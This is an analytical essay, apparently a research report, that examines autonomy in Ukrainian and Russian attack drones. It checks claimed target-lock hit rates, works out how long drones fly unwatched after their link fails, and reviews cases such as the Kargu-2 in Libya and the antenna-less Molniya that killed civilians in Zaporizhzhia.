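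According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the functions had become routine in Ukraine by 2026, but most uncrewed systems still failed when jamming or terrain cut their link. Valle reported in June 2026, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that pilots still flew the drones by hand and left only the last part of the flight to software. Nobody seems to have published the share of drones with target lock in 2026, so Zhluktenko's "many" could mean a tenth or a half. Russia has the technology too. An unnamed defence industry source told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that target lock made Russian drones completely resistant to jamming, but that cannot be true of a drone that loses its link before the pilot finds a target.

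### Where the 70 to 80 percent figure comes from

The best-known claim about target lock, from Bondar's CSIS study, is that onboard guidance raises the success rate of attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Nobody appears to have measured this in a trial. The study relies on several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, some of which may sell the guidance, who "agreed that these figures are correct". It does not give the number of flights, their dates or a definition of success.

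Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* later quoted the figures without this background, as did Breaking Defense, which used them to suggest that a million such drones would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The hit rates alone do not support that estimate. If half of a fleet became four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet would score 2.5 times as many hits, so a twelve-fold rise would also need almost five times as many drones.

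CSIS says attacks become "three to four times more likely to succeed", but going from 15 to 75 percent is a five-fold rise. The smaller multiple is right only if the success rate starts at 20 percent, the top of the range given for the starting rate.

Most other estimates of that starting success rate are higher. Front-line operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 percent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 percent got there. Jajcay's team hit the intended target, with a successful detonation, on 43 percent of flights. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team turned down because of weather,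 faults or jamming. Most of his targets had already been hit by something else, so his 43 percent is probably high for fresh or moving ones.

Jajcay's count allows a rough estimate of how much target lock could raise the success rate. Of every 100 flights, 43 succeeded and about 37 ended because of jamming or interference. Another 10 or so reached the target but failed to explode, which leaves about 10 for misses, crashes and flat batteries. So 43 of the 63 flights that kept their link succeeded, or 68 percent. If target lock had rescued all 37 flights that lost their link, and they had then succeeded as often as the other 63, the overall rate would also have been 68 percent. If it had rescued only half of the 37, because the other half lost contact before the pilot had seen a target, the rate would have been about 56 percent.

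A hit rate of 70 to 80 percent is therefore possible, but only if lock saves nearly every drone that jamming would have stopped and also corrects some of the pilots' mistakes. The figure is easier to believe if the interviewees counted only the drones that got far enough to lock on. For example, if 60 percent of drones reach that point and 75 percent of those hit, the company can truthfully report a 75 percent hit rate, even though only 45 percent of the drones launched hit their targets.

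Even the smaller gain would justify the expense. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and Jajcay put the materiel for one FPV flight at about $500. At the higher price, a team like his would break even if its success rate rose from 43 to about 52 percent. Target lock helps new pilots more than skilled ones, and CSIS reported that soldiers could learn to use such features in a day or less, so an army short of experienced pilots has reason to buy it even if the well-known figure is wrong.

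Newer figures give hits but not launches, so they can't show what share of drones hit their targets. In 2026 the National Guard's commander said that its drones hit a target every three minutes, destroyed one every six, and had made 243,000 hits since the invasion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Drones hit enemy target every 3 minutes, destroy one every 6*. At one every three minutes, that many hits would take about 17 months, so the rate must describe a recent period. Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) adds that hits became twice as frequent in 2026 and destroyed targets more than four times as frequent. The Guard moved heavily to fibre sometime before September, which may explain part of the rise, but launching twice as many drones would also have doubled the hits.

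Some units claim far higher success rates. *SOF strike UAV company commander Dzhokhar* reports an almost 100 percent success rate for a special forces unit that ambushes supply vehicles with waiting FPV drones. Because the crews can choose when to strike, this rate is a poor guide to how often drones succeed when they must attack a defended position immediately.

Published American tests provide little evidence about target lock. The New York Times reported on four days of trials in Alaska in June 2025, in which manufacturers flew prototype one-way attack drones at programmed targets while soldiers tried to stop them with electronic equipment. One drone missed by about 80 feet, another nose-dived at launch and a third hit a mountain. The nose-dive sounds more like a fault than the result of jamming. A useful trial would have the same crews fly identical drones against a working jammer, with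 the lock on and off, and count every launch.

### Twenty seconds with nobody watching

Defenders of target lock often say it leaves the decision to a human, because a person chose the target and the software only carries out the choice. Bondar makes a similar case about Ukraine's drones in general in Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, where she disputes the idea that "killer robots" are already at work there. US policy similarly classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selected what it attacks.

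The decision to attack also includes the chance to call it off, which depends on how far the drone flies after the link fails. For illustration, the table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second.

| Link fails at | Time unwatched | Distance a person walks | Why this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4 s | 6 m | Shortest final approach that Euromaidan Press gives for onboard guidance |
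| 300 m | 12 s | 17 m | Edge of a portable Russian jammer's range |
| 500 m | 20 s | 28 m | Midway through a typical approach |
| 1 km | 40 s | 56 m | Longest final approach that Euromaidan Press gives |
| 3 km | 120 s | 168 m | Range that the maker of ZIR, another guidance kit, claims for flight without a link |
| 10 km | 400 s | 560 m | Greatest distance between Jajcay's pilots and their targets |

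Target lock at 100 metres takes almost no control away from the pilot, who could not have stopped the attack at that point even with a perfect link. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, and a drone covers 50 to 75 metres in that time.

If the link fails 500 metres from the target, the pilot loses some control, but little enough to allow for. Suppose the warhead endangers people within 15 metres, and someone could walk 28 metres before the drone arrives. To be confident that nobody can walk into danger, the pilot has to see clear ground for 43 metres around the target, which may fit in the camera picture. If the link fails at 10 km, the clear ground has to extend 575 metres, an area about 180 times as large. No pilot can check that much ground through an FPV camera, and at that distance the camera would not show the target at all. Somebody would have had to choose the target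 from another drone's picture, and the claim that a person made the decision would rest on that older view.

A moving target lengthens the gap between the pilot's choice and the strike. ZIR's maker says its system can hit vehicles travelling at up to 64 km/h. If a lorry drives directly away at that speed, a drone 500 metres behind it gains only about 7 metres per second. The drone catches the lorry after some 69 seconds, about 1.2 km down the road from where the pilot marked it. The pilot never saw that stretch of road, which may run through a village.

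The best argument for target lock is that the realistic alternatives are often worse. Without it, a pilot who loses the video near the ground may already have aimed the drone and let it coast, which leaves it just as unwatched and much less accurate. Jajcay would often use a mortar instead, and nobody can call back a mortar bomb, which may be in the air for 20 seconds or more. If target lock reduces the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, as CSIS suggests, fewer warheads also land where nobody intended.

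These comparisons are fair for a tank in a field, but less so for a person. A soldier who raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones during this war. A pilot watching the screen can see the gesture and turn the drone away. Tracking software keeps following him unless its designers trained it to recognise the gesture. Litnarovych, in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*, reports Russian claims that some Ukrainian drones guide themselves towards people by their faces and body heat, though nobody has independently verified this. Manufacturers do list infantry among the targets the software recognises.

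It also matters how well the pilot can see the target when choosing it. CSIS says software has extended target recognition from about 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat. If the software can identify an object at a distance where the pilot sees only a smudge, the pilot who marks it is partly relying on the software's identification. This is more likely because many FPV drones still send poor analogue pictures. It would help to record the picture the pilot saw when marking the target, so that someone could check later what a person could have recognised in it.

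The software may also lose the object, for instance behind smoke or a barn. It could then fly on to the last known position, break off, or look for the object again. The claim about human decisions is weakest if it looks again, because the drone may settle on a similar vehicle that no person chose. The makers' descriptions do not cover this case. The test suggested earlier, cutting the link and hiding the target, would show what the drone does.

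The US president's June 2026 memorandum sets a stricter standard than requiring a person to choose the target. CSIS notes that it requires AI systems to be controllable, which CSIS takes to mean that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. Operators can do neither when a drone loses its link and finishes an attack by target lock. Read literally, the requirement would also rule out every fire-and-forget missile, so a sensible reading would probably depend on how long operators are cut off and what could change in that time.

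On that reading, target lock preserves most of the human decision when the target is a military vehicle, the drone is within a few hundred metres and the pilot could see the surroundings. The argument weakens with distance, and for people on foot it is almost always weak before the last few seconds of flight. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable avoid the problem within the cable's reach because the pilot can watch and steer until the end, so a commander with both kinds has reason to send the fibre one wherever civilians may be near.

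A unit could also limit the distance at which pilots may lock on. A limit of 300 metres would keep the unwatched time to about 12 seconds against a stationary target. But pilots need to lock on before the drone enters the jammer's range, and an enemy can build jammers with a longer range. If Russian vehicles carried jammers with a range of 600 metres, a crew that kept to the limit would lose most of its drones before it could lock on. The crew would then have to give up the attack, find a long enough control cable, or ask its commander to allow lock-on from 600 metres, which would double the unwatched time.

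## Sending vehicles that will have no contact at all

A pilot who uses target lock sees the target before the link fails. Other vehicles have no link, or their crews don't expect it to last, so nobody can approve an attack after launch. People must instead choose a point on the map, an area to search or a type of target beforehand, and many weapons combine two of these. The more loosely people define the target, the more of the choice is left to the weapon.

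### Weapons that hunted without a link before machine vision

Navies used weapons like this long before software could recognise objects in images. In May 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping the Mark 24, a torpedo that searched for propeller noise and steered towards it. The aircrew chose the area, and the torpedo attacked whatever made the right noise there. This was usually the right target, because the crew had just watched a submarine dive there.

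Later that year the German navy introduced a homing torpedo to use against convoy escorts. Within weeks Allied ships were towing noisemakers to draw it away. The torpedo could also home in on the submarine that had fired it, so U-boat crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after a shot. Historians suspect that at least one U-boat was sunk by its own torpedo.

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and is destroyed in attacking it. It detects enemy radars by their transmissions. Its crew choose the area and the type of target but not the particular radar, so Tan considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Radar is unusually easy to specify as a target because few other objects transmit a similar signal. An enemy can hide a radar from the Harpy by switching it off,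 but loses the radar's protection while it is off.

A cruise missile aimed at a building has a much narrower task, because people have chosen the exact point it should hit. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk missiles already compared camera images of the ground with stored images in the 1980s. The missile used this comparison to stay on course for the chosen point and did not search for other targets.

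### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most cited case of a drone choosing human targets by itself comes from Libya's civil war. In 2020 forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported to the Security Council in March 2021 that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

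On that description, people had set an area and perhaps a type of target, and the software found the individual targets. But a weapon that does not require a link may still have had one. The panel did not identify any attack in which the link was off and software picked the target, nor did it report that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody, although many headlines in 2021 implied that one had. It mentioned ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons in the same sentence, so readers cannot tell which of them hit a convoy. The panel's job was to monitor the arms embargo on Libya, so establishing that the drone was in the country mattered much more than how it picked its targets.

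STM, the manufacturer, disputes that the drone acted autonomously. According to Tan, the company says a human operator carries out an entire Kargu-2 precision strike. STM's chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, and its account of how the weapon is meant to work does not establish how one unit used it in 2020.

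The panel and the company could both be partly right. If an operator marked a lorry and the link then failed, the drone would have finished its attack without a data connection, on a target that a person had chosen. A flight log or the memory of a recovered drone might show what happened, but nobody seems to have published either. The Libyan case is therefore good evidence that armies had such drones by 2020, but only weak evidence that one of them chose whom to attack.

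### Drones that lost their signal over Russian airfields

In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with small drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. Pilots steered the drones over a communications link. Ukraine has said that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, as UNIAN reports, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets.

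Nobody outside Ukraine appears to have confirmed that part of the account. Satellite pictures confirmed that the drones destroyed bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around ten were destroyed. The video Ukraine released from the drones' cameras comes only from drones that were still transmitting, so it cannot show what the others did.

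Even if the whole account is true, people had made most of the decision. They chose the airbases, planned the routes and knew roughly where the bombers stood. Tan describes operators selecting the final groups of targets on their screens, although the drones could also identify and prioritise targets by camera. The software had to choose which aircraft to hit and when to detonate, inside a fenced military site where almost every large aircraft was a lawful target.

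An airfield is probably among the easiest places for this kind of attack, but defenders can still make it harder. Russian crews had been laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers since 2023. A technology official at US Central Command later explained this as an attempt to confuse weapons that recognise targets by comparing images.

### A Molniya with no control antenna

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and foam. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who was then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, wrote on Telegram that one had attacked a Ukrainian site with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. UNIAN reported that he called this a bad sign and predicted that navigation, target search and attack would become fully autonomous. The Ukrainian broadcaster TSN reported more cautiously that, according to preliminary data, the drone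 had no control antenna, which might indicate autonomy.

Five days later a Molniya exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage of Molniya drones believe that people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that its software then picked a target there, probably a propane tank. The drone never reached the target because it failed to avoid a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

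The Ukrainian investigators offer several kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can support:

- **No antenna and no radio signals.** About six drones flew together and none transmitted. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them, but they could have been following a fixed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper's account, points out.
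- **A small Nvidia computer.** Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was its own. It is a civilian product that can process camera images, either for finding the way or for recognising a target.
- **Stored pictures of the terrain.** These would help the drone stay on course.
- **Code for recognising objects.** Ukrainian experts reported that the unencrypted code showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

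The code is the only direct evidence of who chose the target, and the people who have described it work for one side in the war. The New York Times reporters saw the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the article does not show wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The crash proves little, since a drone on a fixed route could have flown into the same wall. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone that selects its own target. Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this depends on the findings holding up. The Insider omits that condition, and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) states the autonomy as a fact.

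"Fully autonomous" may also be too strong if the Ukrainian account is right, because people picked the petrol station. If the software looked for a tank only after the drone arrived, it was choosing which part of a selected place to hit, much as a fire-and-forget missile homes in on one part of a ship. If it would have attacked any propane tank the drone passed on the way, people had chosen only a type of target, and such tanks stand beside homes and shops all over a city. The published accounts suggest that the software took over near the end of the flight but do not say where the search began.

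People endangered civilians most when they decided, before launch, to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. With a working video link, a pilot could have seen anyone standing there and turned away, though he could also have chosen to go on.

By December 2026 the version without an antenna had not replaced the ordinary one. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* describes a larger model that probably sends its video by a digital link, which Ukrainian equipment for intercepting analogue video can't detect. In early November a Ukrainian unit destroyed a five-storey building from which, it reported, Russian crews were directing Molniya strikes. Drones without a link would not need such a building. Price may be one reason the ordinary version is still in use. The materials for a Molniya cost less than $500 and the Nvidia computer costs a few hundred, so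 adding one could nearly double the drone's cost.

### Finding the way without satellites

Navigation and target selection are separate tasks that fail in different ways, though the same camera and computer can do both. A navigation error may cause a drone to hit the house next to the one people selected. If the drone misidentifies an object instead, it may reach the right street and attack an ambulance there.

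The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, is a long-range attack drone that originally flew to fixed coordinates using satellite navigation. In October 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported a warning from Beskrestnov that some Gerans now navigate using stored pictures of the ground. Tomahawk missiles were doing the same with cameras forty years ago. Image-based navigation makes the Gerans harder to divert by jamming satellite signals, but whoever enters the destination still chooses the target.

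The same month, the Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* reported that specialists who take apart recovered drones at a defence ministry institution had just found a magnetometer in a Geran. The sensor measures the Earth's magnetic field, and they suspected that it helps the drone hold its course under jamming. They had not finished their tests and did not know whether Russia would use it widely.

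The specialists judge how far a change has progressed partly by its workmanship. A strapped-on part suggests an experiment, while an airframe built to hold the part suggests production. They also look for the letters "E" or "EE" on the tail fins, which they think stand for "experiment". They can't reliably tell from a single wreck how widely a change will be used. In 2025 they recovered a jet-powered Geran with a camera and a modem for relaying signals through other drones, and could not tell whether more would follow. By the summer of 2026 Russia was using the same equipment in large numbers. The Molniya without an antenna could also go into wide use, or it could remain a trial.

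Those modems increase contact with the drone, letting operators watch the video, change the target during the flight and chase a moving train. One of the specialists said of the operator that "if it is a civilian site, he knows what he is hitting and how". Having an operator does not protect civilians if the operator means to hit them. Russia is making Gerans less dependent on satellites while connecting more of them to operators, so drones that navigate by themselves will not necessarily go on to choose their own targets.

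One reported version would do both jobs. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, a Romanian report that relays Ukrainska Pravda, cites Beskrestnov's description of a "Geran Seeker" with automatic target recognition. It adds that Russian forces seem to have used the drone widely in the Zaporizhzhia region. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, the drone is meant to find and hit priority targets. Neither report includes findings from wreckage. Ukrainian military intelligence has also reported an Nvidia computer of the same kind in a new Russian cruise missile, but its presence alone does not show whether the missile uses it to navigate or to select targets.

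Claims about autonomy can shift even within one paper. A 2026 CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in a drone and that Russia's V2U attack drone comes closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are compatible only if they use different definitions. By "true" autonomy the paper means a drone that takes a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. A weapon can do much less than this and still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

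### Whether Ukraine still keeps a person in the choice

For drones in ordinary use, the evidence supports Zhluktenko and the other Ukrainians quoted earlier, who say that people still choose the targets. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until President Zelensky dismissed him on 17 July 2026, told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces were testing AI in occupied Crimea that selects targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from these tests. Beskrestnov also says both countries are in the early stages of testing such systems in combat. Human choice of targets is therefore Ukraine's normal practice, but Ukraine has not committed itself to keeping it. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that he expects robots to carry out "practically autonomous" operations, though not fully autonomous ones, in real combat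 within 12 months.

Equipment may already be capable of more than crews allow. Tan cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly recognise and track targets by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Crews have the most reason to drop such a rule under heavy jamming.

### Military reasons for keeping a person

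Commanders have reasons to keep a person in the choice that have nothing to do with law or ethics. Most concern wasted weapons.

Misidentification gets worse as the search area grows, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a drone is looking for missile launchers, and its software accepts 90 percent of real launchers, 80 percent of decoys built to look like them, and 1 percent of ordinary lorries (these numbers are invented). The drone meets objects in random order and attacks the first one the software accepts.

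| In the search area | Objects the software would accept, on average | Chance that the drone attacks a real launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 launchers, 20 lorries | 2.0 | 90% |
| 2 launchers, 400 lorries | 5.8 | 31% |
| 2 launchers, 400 lorries, 10 decoys | 13.8 | 13% |

Software that mistakes only one lorry in a hundred for a launcher would still waste most of its attacks in a busy area, because lorries far outnumber launchers. Older weapons that looked for targets without a link avoided this problem mainly by searching areas that contained little else, such as a patch of ocean. A commander can do the same by choosing a small area, but then needs recent information about where the target is.

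That information ages quickly when targets move. Tan imagines a swarm sent against a formation of tanks that somebody saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. The formation the commander selected no longer exists, and Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones may then search for its tanks one by one.

The risk of hitting friendly forces is particularly high in Ukraine, where both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles and have captured some from each other. A drone without a link can't check by radio whose tank it has found, as a pilot could, or be told that its own side has advanced into the search area since launch. A commander would have to keep friendly troops out of the area until every drone had come down, which would hamper an advance.

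The front is also full of wrecks. A pilot can see the damage and decide whether to send another drone, but drones guided by software that recognises the outline of a tank may attack the same burnt-out hull repeatedly. Because a drone with no transmitter sends back no pictures, the crew need a second drone to see the result.

Russia can learn little from a Molniya drone that transmits nothing and falls in Ukrainian territory, unless another drone is watching. Ukraine collects the wreckage and may sometimes learn more. This weakens one argument for moving quickly, CSIS's warning that Russia learns from every engagement with autonomous systems and that an army which only deliberates can't keep up.

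### Whether jamming will push people out

CSIS argues that every drone's critical weakness is its "tether", the link to an operator, and that only AI that can find and identify targets on its own will remove this weakness. Fedorov expects systems that attack targets autonomously to come next, followed by battles between autonomous drones, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*.

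The table above can show when jamming makes software more attractive than a pilot. Suppose a commander sends one drone on each of 100 missions into the area with 400 lorries. To favour the software, assume that every drone without a link finds something and hits it. The software then destroys a launcher in 31 of the 100 missions. Pilots who always choose correctly destroy more launchers as long as more than 31 of their drones keep the link. If jamming leaves only 10 drones with a link, the software destroys about three times as many launchers as the pilots, but it also hits about 69 lorries that the pilots would have left alone.

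Whether jamming leads an army to replace pilots with software then depends on how the commander regards hitting the lorries. The commander may be glad to hit enemy supply vehicles near the front. If the lorries belong to farmers, those 69 attacks are a disaster for the people in them, and an army that cares about this will accept destroying fewer launchers. In the area with only 20 lorries, software does better once pilots lose more than one drone in ten, so armies will probably give up pilots first where they expect few civilians, such as at sea, over airfields or in combat between drones. The Zaporizhzhia attack, if the Ukrainian account is right, suggests that an army that does not much mind hitting civilians has less reason to limit pilotless drones to such places.

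Armies also respond to jamming by protecting the link. Fibre-optic cables, relays and the Geran's modems all keep a pilot in contact. Over 2026 these seem to have spread faster than drones that choose their own targets, although nobody has published figures for such drones. Fibre has a limited reach and relays need extra aircraft, so the case for using software instead grows with distance. A long-range drone sent to a fixed target, such as a refinery, needs neither a link nor the ability to choose a target, because people can enter the coordinates beforehand.

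Armies also want autonomy because they are short of people. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single FPV attack, including a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. In Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, Fedorov says sensors, drones and machine guns on automated turrets could replace most frontline infantry, which he argues would save soldiers' lives. A fibre-optic cable prevents jamming, but the drone still needs a pilot, so an army short of soldiers would have a reason to let software choose targets even if its links never failed.
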